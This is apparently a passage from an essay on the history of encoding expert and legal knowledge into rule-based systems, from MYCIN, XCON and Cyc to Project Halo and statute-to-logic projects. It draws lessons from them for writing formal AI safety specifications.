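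MYCIN's builders planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, attributes this more to the way doctors had to use the program than to the quality of its rules. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation and could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. Most would rather telephone a colleague. MYCIN's retirement therefore does little to show that its rules were inadequate, though the project is good evidence about how hard it is to write such rules.

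### Feigenbaum's diagnosis

Edward Feigenbaum led the Stanford group that built these systems. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem in the building of applications-oriented intelligent agents". He was explaining why the group had built META-DENDRAL, a program that worked out rules for itself. An older program, DENDRAL, used such rules to infer a molecule's structure from how it broke apart in a mass spectrometer.

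The proposed remedy worked in chemistry. META-DENDRAL's rules rivalled those that the group had obtained from chemists, and it found good rules for one family of molecules whose theory chemists had not fully worked out. But it learned from recorded spectra of molecules whose structures were already known, and it is harder to supply the right answers in advance for a concept like harm.

Feigenbaum also explained why specialists are hard to interview. Much of an expert's knowledge consists of good guesses and good practice, which the expert cannot state on request: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." Feigenbaum believed that a second person could still uncover this knowledge by patiently analyzing many specific problems. PUFF supports this for a narrow field. Engineers drew its 55 rules from 100 cases, using less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than ten person-weeks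 of their own. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with expert diagnoses roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. PUFF worked from instrument readings and a short list of possible diseases, so the engineers and the specialist had little need to settle what their terms meant.

### Why larger rule bases were slow to build

Tacit knowledge was one cause, and the MYCIN team partly worked around it. They found that specialists criticised the rules much better when looking at a particular patient than in the abstract, and built a program called TEIRESIAS based on this finding. When a specialist disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS led them back through the chain of rules to the step where the reasoning went wrong and helped them correct it. MYCIN's specialists never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely, but the idea of correcting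 rules on real cases persisted.

Specialists disagreed with each other in ways that better interviewing would not have resolved. In the 1979 evaluation, most judges agreed with MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis drugs for one patient, but two rated it unacceptable. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges would have started with penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four wanted a second drug. When experts used different concepts, the team had no tool for reconciling them, so it appointed a knowledge base "czar" to keep the rules coherent. This makes the rules consistent but gives one person the last word in medical disputes. Feigenbaum was more hopeful, suggesting that the consensus reached while building a system might be worth more than the program.

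The rules also interacted. The builders had assumed that a specialist could write a new rule without reading the old ones or learning how the engine worked, but specialists found it hard to choose a certainty factor without comparing similar rules. They also had to know that MYCIN stopped pursuing a rule if the evidence for a condition did not exceed 0.2, a cut-off that spared doctors some pointless questions. Two rules that each gave 0.1 in favour of *Streptococcus* combined to 0.19, so they still fell short. The team sometimes set certainty factors with the cut-off in mind, and another specialist reading such a rule could not have told that its number reflected the software as well as medical opinion.

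Other knowledge was missing because nobody had thought to mention it. The computer scientist John McCarthy tested MYCIN by deliberately reporting that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, and the program accepted it. Cyc later tried to fill gaps of this kind by encoding common sense.

The rules also left out the reasons behind them. Contrary to the team's expectation, a knowledge base good enough to treat patients was not good enough to teach students. Specialists had compressed several steps of reasoning into a single rule, such as the one against giving tetracycline to young children. The drug stains developing teeth, but a student who sees only the rule cannot judge whether a dangerous infection would justify an exception.

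### XCON and a domain that kept changing

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON, an expert system originally named R1, checked each order and worked out how the parts fitted together. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for this before development of XCON began in December 1978. According to a short history, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. A higher estimate, about $40 million, is attributed to DEC.

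XCON also became harder to maintain as it grew. It started with a few hundred rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years the system had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about twelve rules every working day. XCON still performed well, but DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

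The difficulty with XCON was keeping thousands of connected rules in step with a changing product line. Tacit knowledge explains little of this, because DEC designed many of the products that XCON configured and the relevant facts were often available in the company. A safety specification could face the same problem even if its first version were perfect, because new tools, drugs or forms of fraud would keep appearing. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that rules need revising and propose meta-contracts to govern how people change other contracts, but these do not supply the people to do the revising.

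### Dreyfus and Forsythe

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that expert systems rested on a mistake about skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, described five stages from novice to expert. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor gave, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation, including the sound of the engine, without consulting a rule. When an engineer insists on rules, the expert falls back on the ones beginners learn, so a system built from them should reach competence but not expertise.

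Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck had given a rival account in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). They held that practice compiles rules into a form that no longer needs attention, as when someone ties a shoelace, and that careful work can recover them. The brothers answered that there is no reason to think the rules are still there. The two accounts imply different limits on how good a rule-based system can become, and the early evidence was mixed. Hubert Dreyfus pointed to INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine, which missed 18 of 43 diagnoses in a published test. Hospital clinicians missed 15, and the experts who discussed the cases missed 8. MYCIN's result points the other way, but it is a weaker counterexample than it looks because everyone in that test worked from a written summary. Somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to record, which takes much of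 the skill that Dreyfus described.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe blamed the engineers' methods instead. She spent years observing expert-system laboratories from the inside and published the best-known account of them, *Engineering Knowledge*, in 1993. The engineers spoke of "extracting" knowledge, as if it were a substance in the expert's head. They relied on interviews, seldom watched experts at work, and treated messy or contradictory answers as a defect in the expert. They were therefore likely to miss what experts do without mentioning it and what they rely on colleagues for. Observation and better interviews should help a good deal if Forsythe was right, but only a little if the Dreyfus brothers were.

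The MYCIN team's writings partly support Forsythe's criticism. *Knowledge Engineering* defines knowledge acquisition as the "transfer and transformation" of expertise, and admits that the team underestimated the intellectual effort of building a good knowledge base. But the engineers also spent considerable time trying to understand how the specialists saw their field as a whole, which is more than simple transfer. Van Melle adds that some specialists found that writing rules clarified their view of the subject and made their decisions more consistent. For them, the interviews seem to have produced new knowledge as well as recorded what they already knew. Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's leaders, took the criticism seriously enough to write a paper with Forsythe in 1989 on the pitfalls of interviewing experts.

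Other practitioners concentrated on picking suitable problems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the field's "unrealistic expectations" with the results of actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing applications. *Major Lessons from This Work* similarly recommends that problems for systems built on MYCIN's engine have possible answers known in advance, a narrow scope and a bounded vocabulary. Ammann limits guaranteed safe AI to well-understood domains for much the same reason. The advice is sensible, but it avoids the bottleneck by excluding the problems where the bottleneck is worst.

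### KADS: building a model first

In the 1980s, European researchers led by the University of Amsterdam developed a method called KADS. They rejected the idea of extraction and instead had engineers build a model of the task before writing any rules. The model separates three kinds of knowledge. For lung disease, the *domain* layer would hold facts, such as which readings go with emphysema. The *inference* layer would list the basic steps, such as turning a reading into "severe obstruction" and matching it to a disease. The *task* layer would give the order of those steps. KADS also included a library of ready-made patterns for common tasks such as diagnosis and assessment, so an engineer could prepare questions before the first interview.

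KADS addressed a weakness of earlier systems such as MYCIN, whose rules mixed medical facts with strategy. MYCIN's builders later concluded that separating the two would make a knowledge base easier to build and maintain. KADS and its successor, CommonKADS, became widely used in Europe, but it is hard to say how much labour they saved because few controlled studies compared the effort of building the same system in different ways. Even with a better plan for the interviews, the specialist still had to supply the facts, the engineer had to translate them, and someone had to settle disagreements.

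### Ripple-down rules: correcting one case at a time

Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney maintained GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. Its rules grew longer and more tangled as they corrected rare errors. They noticed that experts rarely explain how they reached a conclusion. Instead, experts justify the conclusion, and the justification depends on which alternative they are arguing against. In the late 1980s, Compton's group introduced *ripple-down rules*, a method that requires only that justification from the expert.

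A simplified thyroid example shows the procedure. The system has one rule: if the hormone TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid. With the rule it stores the case that prompted it, a patient with high TSH who was taking no medication. A new patient also has high TSH but already takes thyroid hormone, and the system gives the same report. The pathologist rejects it and enters the right comment, that the dose may be too low. The system then lists the differences between the two patients, and the pathologist picks the one that matters, "takes thyroid hormone". This becomes an exception to the first rule:

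IF TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid, EXCEPT IF the patient takes thyroid hormone, in which case report that the dose may be too low.

The exception applies only where the first rule would have fired, so the pathologist doesn't need to know the other rules. The exception also cannot change the result for the stored patient, because the pathologist chose a condition that this patient fails. Later corrections become exceptions to exceptions. The method thus addresses two causes of the bottleneck, because the expert judges a case instead of stating a general rule, and the structure limits how far a new rule can disturb old ones.

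The method worked on a large scale. In the early 1990s, a pathologist at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney built up a system called PEIRS to about 2,000 rules while it was in daily use, without a knowledge engineer. Each rule took a few minutes to add. Compton and colleagues later published records from a commercial laboratory whose pathologists added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, while the software interpreted six million cases. XCON took seven years to accumulate fewer than half as many rules. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage, because each of its rules is a small correction and interpreting a blood test is a narrower job than configuring a computer. Even so, the specialists were keeping the rules up to date themselves, as a minor part of their normal work.

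The method has drawbacks. Experts may have to enter the same knowledge in several places, because an exception in one branch has no effect in another. The method protects only stored cases, so a correction may break others that the system once handled correctly. Two pathologists who disagree will still write conflicting corrections. Someone must also choose the measurements in advance, since the expert can only pick from differences that the system records.

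The most serious limit of ripple-down rules for a safety specification is that an expert writes each rule only after noticing that the system has given a wrong answer. This is workable in a laboratory, where the pathologist can correct a bad comment before it reaches the doctor and thousands of ordinary cases arrive every day. But a formal guarantee is supposed to hold before the system acts, including in cases nobody has seen. Experts could review simulated cases instead, and would probably find that easier than defining harm from scratch, but the rules would be only as complete as the simulations.

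## Cyc and Project Halo: encoding common sense and textbooks

MYCIN accepted a male patient with amniotic fluid because it had no common-sense knowledge. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down such knowledge by hand in logic. Cyc began at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two obstacles to building large programs. The programs take a lot of labour to build, and they are brittle, meaning that they tend to fail on problems their builders did not foresee. They thought a large store of everyday knowledge would reduce both obstacles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc, gives the example of a program for skin diseases. Its rules are useless outside dermatology, and it cannot detect when a problem falls outside dermatology. A program that also held the rule "Inanimate objects don't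 get diseases" could at least avoid diagnosing a rusty car.

### Why Lenat expected the hand-coding to end

Lenat planned to enter only enough knowledge by hand for Cyc to learn the rest by reading. But reading itself requires knowledge. A person who reads "The nurse dropped the vial and swept up the pieces" assumes that the vial was glass, that it broke when it hit the floor, and that the pieces were pieces of the vial. The sentence states none of this, and a program without those facts cannot translate it correctly into logic. Once the program had enough facts, most of any new text would be familiar, and it could add the unfamiliar part to its store.

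Lenat (1995) calls this starting store a "critical mass" and recalls that learning through language was supposed to begin in the mid-1990s. He and his colleague Mary Shepherd thought they had little chance of success but saw no alternative. By one account, Lenat estimated in 1986 that the project would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

### Microtheories

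A single store of common sense soon runs into contradictions. In company law a corporation is a person, and in biology every person has a heart. A program that combined these statements would conclude that Microsoft has a heart. If it also included the statement that no company has a heart, it would contain a contradiction, from which standard logic allows any statement to be derived.

Cyc's builders therefore divided the store into *microtheories*, contexts each with its own assumptions. The statements within a microtheory must be consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other. A microtheory can inherit the contents of a more general one, so engineers could enter the rules of arithmetic once and use them everywhere.

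This made a very large knowledge base manageable, but someone still had to decide which microtheory a question belonged to. A rule against harming any person would cover corporations in the legal microtheory and only human beings in the biological one. Both versions are consistent, so a consistency check would not show which one the rule's author meant.

### What Cyc cost and how people judge it

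*Cyc*, Liu's critical history from 2025, puts the project's total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cycorp, which Lenat founded in the mid-1990s to continue the work, says the first decade alone took $100 million of research money. Lenat's higher estimate of the labour was therefore about right, but after all that work Cyc still could not replace hand-coding with reading.

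The number of rules is a poor measure of how much Cyc contained. Suppose a biologist enters 10,000 groups of animals. These groups form almost 50 million pairs, and Cyc could hold a separate rule for each pair that does not overlap, such as "no mouse is a moose". It could instead hold a single rule with the same consequences, that any two groups are separate unless Cyc has information that one contains the other. The $7 per rule that Liu's figures imply therefore means little.

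Liu considers Cyc a failure and finds "no evidence of its general intelligence", a problem that Cycorp's secrecy made worse. Cycorp did find practical uses for Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic that would let doctors ask in English for patients who suited a clinical study and see the reasoning behind each match. Even with its millions of rules, Cyc needed new information for this task.

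More sympathetic assessments mostly defend Cyc's aim. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that useful AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge about the world. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, write that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc "still persists". Language models have since learned much everyday knowledge from text, so Lenat was wrong that there was no alternative to hand-coding a critical mass of it. But nobody can read a language model's knowledge line by line or use it as the axioms of a proof, as they can with Cyc's rules.

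### The Halo pilot

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for tests of large knowledge bases in the 1990s. Its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme (1996–2000) aimed to show that teams could quickly build systems with over 100,000 axioms and use them to answer questions. A successor, Rapid Knowledge Formation, developed tools that let subject experts enter knowledge themselves. One of its evaluations used about ten pages of a biology textbook, but the test questions did not come from an established exam.

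Project Halo used a harder test. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences and explain its answers. For a six-month pilot that began in 2002, Vulcan hired three teams: Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a group led by the research institute SRI International. Each had four months to encode the same 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Vulcan then cut off the teams' access to their systems and released 100 new questions, modelled on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam that American school students take for university credit.

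The systems could not read English, so the teams spent two weeks translating the questions into logic. A panel checked the translations for *faithfulness*, the property that a formal statement means the same as the informal one it translates. A translation failed if a student fluent in both languages could infer anything from it that the English did not support. Three chemistry professors then graded the answers and the explanations. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, give the results:

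| Team | Correct answers | Marks for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

SRI's score corresponds to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, enough for credit at many universities and close to the average student's result. The comparison somewhat overstates the systems' ability, since the exam covered only part of the syllabus and people did the translating. Still, this was a real success, because the questions varied widely, nobody on the teams had seen them in advance, and Vulcan had deliberately made the exam hard enough to expose the technology's weaknesses.

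The encoding was also expensive, costing each team roughly $10,000 a page, or about $700,000 for the 70 pages. Barker and colleagues report that SRI's work took 28 person-months. Chemists spent six person-months condensing the 70 pages into a 35-page list of explicit laws and terms. Engineers spent four designing ways to represent chemistry, fifteen encoding about 150 laws and 65 terms, and three on the explanations. A single law sometimes needed as many as 40 rules.

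Cycorp's score fits poorly with Lenat's theory. Its knowledge base was about 100 times as large as the others, yet the team could not show any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. Part of the gap came from exam technique. When Cycorp's system could not prove one multiple-choice answer right, it tried to prove the others wrong, and it sometimes returned several letters and got no marks. It did slightly better than its rivals on the detailed-answer questions. Four months were not enough for Cycorp's engineers to get an advantage from common sense, so the pilot doesn't show that common sense is useless for chemistry.

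### Where the chemistry went wrong

The teams traced every lost mark to a cause, using a list of failure types they had drawn up beforehand. Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) admit in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* that the list needed finer and more precise categories, but the individual failures are informative.

Some errors came from engineers who did not know chemistry. SRI's engineers wrote that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids, which any chemist would have recognised as false. They also assumed that every question about an ionic equation concerns chemicals in solution, but the exam included a question about a chemical heated to 300°C.

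All three systems failed a question about the pH of an extremely dilute solution of phenol, a very weak acid, and whether that value was acceptable. The usual shortcut is to multiply the acid's constant, 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, by its concentration, 10⁻⁵, and take the square root. This gives a hydrogen-ion concentration of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ and a pH of 7.4, which would make the acid solution slightly alkaline. A good student sees that this is absurd and remembers that the shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions from the water itself, but the systems included the shortcut without the knowledge of when it becomes unreliable.

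The three systems also failed to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. Their knowledge bases distinguished the two, but the teams had not given the systems a way to reason about the distinction.

Barker and colleagues concluded that the engineers' ignorance of chemistry made their work slow and error-prone, and that chemists should do the encoding once they had suitable tools.

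### Scientists as encoders

Vulcan's next phase, which began in 2004, tested this idea in biology, chemistry and physics. SRI, Boeing and the University of Texas built AURA, software that let scientists encode a textbook by drawing diagrams. To describe a cell, a biologist drew a box for the cell and boxes for its parts, then labelled each connecting line with a relation such as "has part" or "is inside". AURA turned the diagram into logic. The scientists could not add relations themselves and had to ask the engineers for any that were missing. The MYCIN team had found that settling the concepts was the hardest part of the job, and engineers still did much of that work in AURA.

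*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes the evaluation, which an outside firm ran. Three scientists who had worked with AURA's developers for months each encoded one subject. Their systems scored 73% to 79% on questions the scientists had seen in advance. On the full set of new questions, they scored 47% in biology and 18% in chemistry. The physics score is 36% in the article's chart but more than 40% in its text. The chemist had fitted the knowledge too closely to the practice questions, and AURA could not represent some step-by-step procedures that chemistry needs.

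Nine newcomers, mostly graduate students, got 20 hours of training and about 120 hours to encode the same material. An encoding by one of the better biology newcomers scored only 21% on questions chosen to suit AURA, but reached 60% after another 180 hours of work. An encoding by SRI's own biologist, also limited to 120 hours, scored 60%, so experience with the tool mattered as well as knowledge of biology.

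A team of three biologists in India did best. They divided up the work, discussed it and combined the results, and their system answered 75% of all the new biology questions. They spent roughly 360 hours in total, about as long as the three newcomers in biology.

| Encoders | Material | Working time | Hours per page | Score on all new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI's pilot team | 70 pages of chemistry | 28 person-months | about 64 | 49% |
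| SRI's biologist, with AURA | 44 pages of biology | about 600 hours | about 14 | 47% |
| Team in India, with AURA | 44 pages of biology | about 360 hours | about 8 | 75% |

The hours for the pilot assume 160 working hours a month. The pilot used a different exam, so its score is not comparable with the other two. The AURA rows exclude the work of the engineers who built the software and its library of general concepts. Even so, labour per page fell a lot, because the tools were better and people who understood the subject could do the work.

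Mark Greaves, Vulcan's director of knowledge systems, claimed an even larger saving in Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* (2008), from $10,000 a page to $100, with about 40% of answers correct. He was describing an earlier experiment and gave no breakdown. At the rates in the table, $100 a page would have paid SRI's biologist about $7 an hour and the Indian team about $12. The claim is therefore believable only if the labour was cheap and the figure leaves out the cost of the tools.

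### Why a written textbook was still expensive

Textbook writers leave out what they expect readers to supply. The passage on cells that Gunning and colleagues use to demonstrate AURA includes the sentence "all cells contain chromosomes". AURA's version states that for every cell there exists a chromosome that is part of it. Read literally, this is false, because mature human red blood cells have no chromosomes. Biologists know that the textbook's "all" allows for such exceptions, which a logical "for all" rules out. The same passage calls ribosomes "tiny". The encoder had to specify what they were tiny compared with, and the diagram gives "tangible entity", a broad category that also includes mountains.

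SRI later extended the biology work to about two dozen chapters. *KB Bio 101* (Chaudhri, Elenius and colleagues, 2014) reports that this took biologists at least 12 person-years and engineers another five, and produced more than 100,000 axioms. The system correctly answered over 90% of the biologists' own 2,000 test questions. *Inquire Biology* (Chaudhri, Cheng and colleagues, 2013) describes a first controlled experiment in which community college students who used an electronic textbook built on this knowledge outperformed students who used the same book in print or as an ordinary e-book.

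The biologists still had no good way to represent some sentences, such as "Energy exists in various forms", which asserts variety without listing the forms. They also had trouble with causes that are arrangements rather than events, such as an electron's position giving it energy. To represent water's versatility as a solvent, they entered a range of solutions in water. This list may be enough to answer exam questions, but it does not define versatility.

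AURA also saved the scientists work by inferring facts that the knowledge base did not strictly imply. If a biologist marked two water molecules in a diagram as the same molecule, AURA treated their matching hydrogen atoms as the same too. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences can produce errors, but say they rarely did. A formal guarantee could not rest on them, so someone would have to state or prove the missing facts. Formalising the same pages for a proof would probably have taken longer than the table suggests.

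These costs matter for Omohundro's suggestion that AI could translate textbooks and manuals into formal models for proof assistants. AURA's designers decided against automatic reading because they did not expect any technique of the time to represent the text accurately enough. Language models can now do much of the drafting, which should greatly reduce the hours per page. But even a perfectly literal translation of "all cells contain chromosomes" is a false axiom, and a person or program has to know enough biology to catch it.

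## Turning legislation into code

Statutes should be among the easiest informal rules to formalise, because the people who draft them try to write down exceptions, which a textbook writer can leave to the reader's common sense. The best-known attempt is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), in which Sergot, Sadri and colleagues at Imperial College London translated most of a new citizenship law into the form of logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of if–then rules.

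The Imperial group chose the British Nationality Act 1981 because it was fairly self-contained and so new that no court had yet interpreted it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and August 1983 without legal help. The whole Act came to about 500 rules. If Sadri worked full time, each page took about six hours, slightly less than the best Project Halo team needed per page of a biology textbook. But Vulcan had outside examiners mark Halo's answers, whereas the Imperial group tested its program on only a limited number of real and imaginary people.

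Feigenbaum's bottleneck was getting knowledge out of an expert's head. Sergot and colleagues attributed the speed to that problem being "almost entirely absent" from legislation, because the law is already on paper.

### A newborn found abandoned

Under section 1(1) of the Act, a child born in the United Kingdom is a British citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country at the time. As a rule:

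x is a British citizen IF x was born in the UK, AND the birth was on or after 1 January 1983, AND a parent of x qualified at the time.

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion, as MYCIN did, and asks the user for whatever the rules cannot settle.

Section 1(2) deals with newborns whom someone finds abandoned in the UK. The law presumes that such a child meets the conditions of section 1(1), "unless the contrary is shown". Sadri's group wrote this roughly as follows:

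x is a British citizen IF someone found x abandoned in the UK as a newborn, AND this was on or after 1 January 1983, AND NOT [x was NOT born in the UK on or after that date], AND NOT [x was NOT born to a parent who qualified].

In ordinary logic, two negations cancel out, so the last condition would require proof that a parent qualified, which nobody can give for a child whose parents are unknown.

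Prolog normally uses a different "not", called *negation as failure*, in which the program concludes "not P" when every attempt to show P fails. This suits most exceptions in the Act, since it is natural to assume that an exception doesn't apply unless someone can show that it does. But if both negations in the clause work this way, the clause fails again. The program cannot show that an unknown parent qualified, so it concludes that no parent did, treats the contrary as shown, and denies the child citizenship.

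The clause needs one negation of each kind. The outer "not" has to mean "nobody has shown that", and the inner one has to mean "it is false that". The results differ whenever some of the facts are missing:

| What people know about the parents | Both negations as failure | One of each kind, as the Act intends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No citizenship | Citizenship |
| One parent qualified | Citizenship | Citizenship |
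| One did not qualify, the other is unknown | No citizenship | Citizenship |
| Neither qualified | No citizenship | No citizenship |

Prolog offered only negation as failure, so the group replaced the inner negations with positive statements. "Not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK". For the parents, the program had to identify both the father and the mother and establish that neither qualified. There were too many routes to citizenship or settlement to define "did not qualify" in full, so the program asked the user instead.

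The same choice comes up in any rule about missing evidence. "The agent may run a command unless someone shows that it is harmful" and "the agent may run a command only if someone shows that it is harmless" have the same effect whenever the facts are known, but only the first permits commands that nobody has studied. An engineer who translates "unless" carelessly could turn one rule into the other.

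The exercise also exposed a gap in the law. If the parents turn up later and neither qualified, the reason for the child's citizenship disappears. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this in the Act and suspected that its drafters had not thought of it. The group showed the program to Home Office officials who had worked on the Act, and the officials said such a tool could help with drafting.

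### What the translators had to decide

The text did not settle everything the program needed. For example, the rules had to give the date each person became a citizen. A foundling should probably become one at birth, since the law treats the child as if section 1(1) applied, but the date of birth may be unknown. The group, not Parliament, chose to use the date on which someone found the child, which differs from the date of birth by at most a few days.

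Other passages were harder to translate, such as conditions about people who would have become citizens "but for" having died or given up their citizenship. Taken literally, these conditions depend on a hypothetical history. The group decided that the drafters had used this wording only to avoid repeating a long list of conditions, so it wrote out separate rules for people who had died. The group found this extremely tedious, and thought that working out what the drafters had meant was harder than expressing it in logic.

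Later sections of the Act also forced the group to change rules it had already written. Under section 47, a child born outside marriage can become legitimate when the parents marry, and under section 50 a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children. Someone can therefore become a child's legal father years after the birth. The group had to change "z is a parent of x" to "z is a parent of x on a certain date", along with every rule that mentioned a parent. Once there were hundreds of rules, the group found that the difficulty of a change was largely a matter of luck. DEC's engineers had a similar experience with XCON, but they had to keep up with changing products, while the group was only revising its understanding of an unchanged Act.

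Sergot and colleagues defended this trial and error by comparing their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. They wrote that people can rigorously derive theorems from axioms but have no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms. This is the third premise of the argument about specifications, stated by researchers who were optimistic about formalisation.

### No vehicles in the park

The Act also contains phrases that no further reading will make precise, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of such terms in the late 1950s, using a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Rule-makers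 cannot foresee every case, so they have not decided all of them. Hart called this feature of language *open texture*, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

The park rule is easy to write in logic:

x is forbidden IF x is a vehicle AND x is in the park.

The only hard part of coding a ban on vehicles is defining "vehicle". If a programmer defines it as anything with wheels and a motor, the ban covers electric wheelchairs but not horse-drawn carriages. A longer definition can fix both errors, but the programmer will have to decide again what counts as a vehicle when the next unforeseen machine appears.

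Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that the meanings of words did not settle even the cases in Hart's core. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. The same is true of an ambulance driving in to reach an injured child. If Fuller is right, a better definition of "vehicle" would not be enough, because people also use a rule's purpose to decide clear cases.

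The Imperial group left the interpretation of open-textured terms to the user. In the Act, vague terms occur only at the lowest level of detail, while the main rules depend on facts such as dates and places of birth. The program could therefore assume that a vague condition was met and state the assumption in its answer, as in "the applicant qualifies, provided that he or she is of good character." This works because an official will read the answer and judge the applicant's character.

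### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject in the 1980s, became the best-known critic of this work. He looks back on the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). Leith objects that a statute has no fixed content that a technician could copy into rules. Its meaning depends on how judges and lawyers read it in a particular case, so whoever encodes it chooses a reading, and the finished program presents that choice as if it were the law. He caricatures the result as two opponents coming to court, each with a printout that proves them right.

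Leith also blamed Hart, whose picture of a large settled core had encouraged lawyers to think most of the law was ready for encoding. Leith and John Morison interviewed practitioners for a book about barristers and found that they valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of legal rules. One said that the choice of judge makes a difference in all but a very few clear cases. Another described the licensing trade, where courts have had to define every word of the statute because breweries will pay to contest the smallest point.

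This is weaker evidence about law in general than it looks, because barristers mostly see disputes, and someone whose parents are both British rarely needs one to establish citizenship. Hart's settled core may be large even though its cases seldom reach a courtroom. The licensing example matters more for AI safety. Words that once seemed clear become disputed when someone stands to gain from a different reading, and a capable system optimising against a written rule may put the same pressure on its wording.

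The Imperial group's aims were narrower than Leith's attack suggests. In their 1986 article they stressed that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning, which they called a much harder problem. They had represented the text of the Act so that a computer could derive its consequences, and left people to decide whether the facts of a case fitted the words. This answers the charge that they confused a statute with the practice of law, but it doesn't fully answer the charge about hidden interpretation, because someone had to choose the date on which a foundling becomes a citizen. The article discusses that choice openly, but the program can show its users only the date and the rule it applied, not why that rule is the right reading of the Act.

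Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, two of the group's members, later accepted part of the critics' argument. *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990) distinguishes simple systems, which contain a single fixed interpretation of a text, from complex ones, which contain several conflicting interpretations. Simple systems suit routine administration. Complex ones are needed for testing draft legislation and for advising citizens, who may need to know that a more favourable reading exists. By then the approach had spread, and Tiscornia's *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (1995) describes a decade of further projects, most of them European.

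### Several people encode the same law

If encoding involves interpretation, two people who encode the same statute should get different results. An Australian research team tested this in 2020 by having three legally trained research assistants encode parts of the country's Copyright Act. In the first week, each worked alone on four exceptions that permit "fair dealing" with a copyrighted work for purposes such as research or news reporting. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then worked alone on three other sections, which define copyright and infringement.

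The assistants wrote in a logic designed for legal rules, which can mark an action as obligatory, permitted or forbidden and can rank one rule above another. Its basic units, called *atoms*, are statements that are either true or false, such as "the person owns the copyright". The team measured the share of atoms and rules that each pair of assistants had in common.

In the first week, the three assistants shared about 4% of their atoms and none of their rules. Much of the disagreement was superficial, because they had given different names to the same thing. Some had also split the text more finely than others. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single atom, while another separated the two. Both versions look reasonable, but an Australian court has considered "research" and "study" separately, so the coarser version could lose a legal distinction. The legislation also lists factors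 that a decision-maker must consider when judging whether a use is fair. One of the three assistants encoded these factors as plain facts, which removed the duty to consider them.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports a follow-up in which eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned a common method. For each provision, they first had to write its atoms using one of five sentence patterns, such as subject–predicate–object, so that "copyright subsists in the work" became Copyright_Subsist_Work. They then marked what the provision obliged, permitted or forbade, arranged the atoms into if–then form, and wrote the rule in logic. Researchers monitored them while they encoded the sections on copyright and infringement. The groups then encoded the fair dealing exceptions and one other section without supervision.

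| Who encoded, and how | Shared atoms, as written | Shared atoms, after matching | Shared rules, as written | Shared rules, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three assistants, alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Three assistants, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Two groups with a common method, unsupervised | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Two groups with a common method, monitored | 89% | about 97% | 87% | about 97% |

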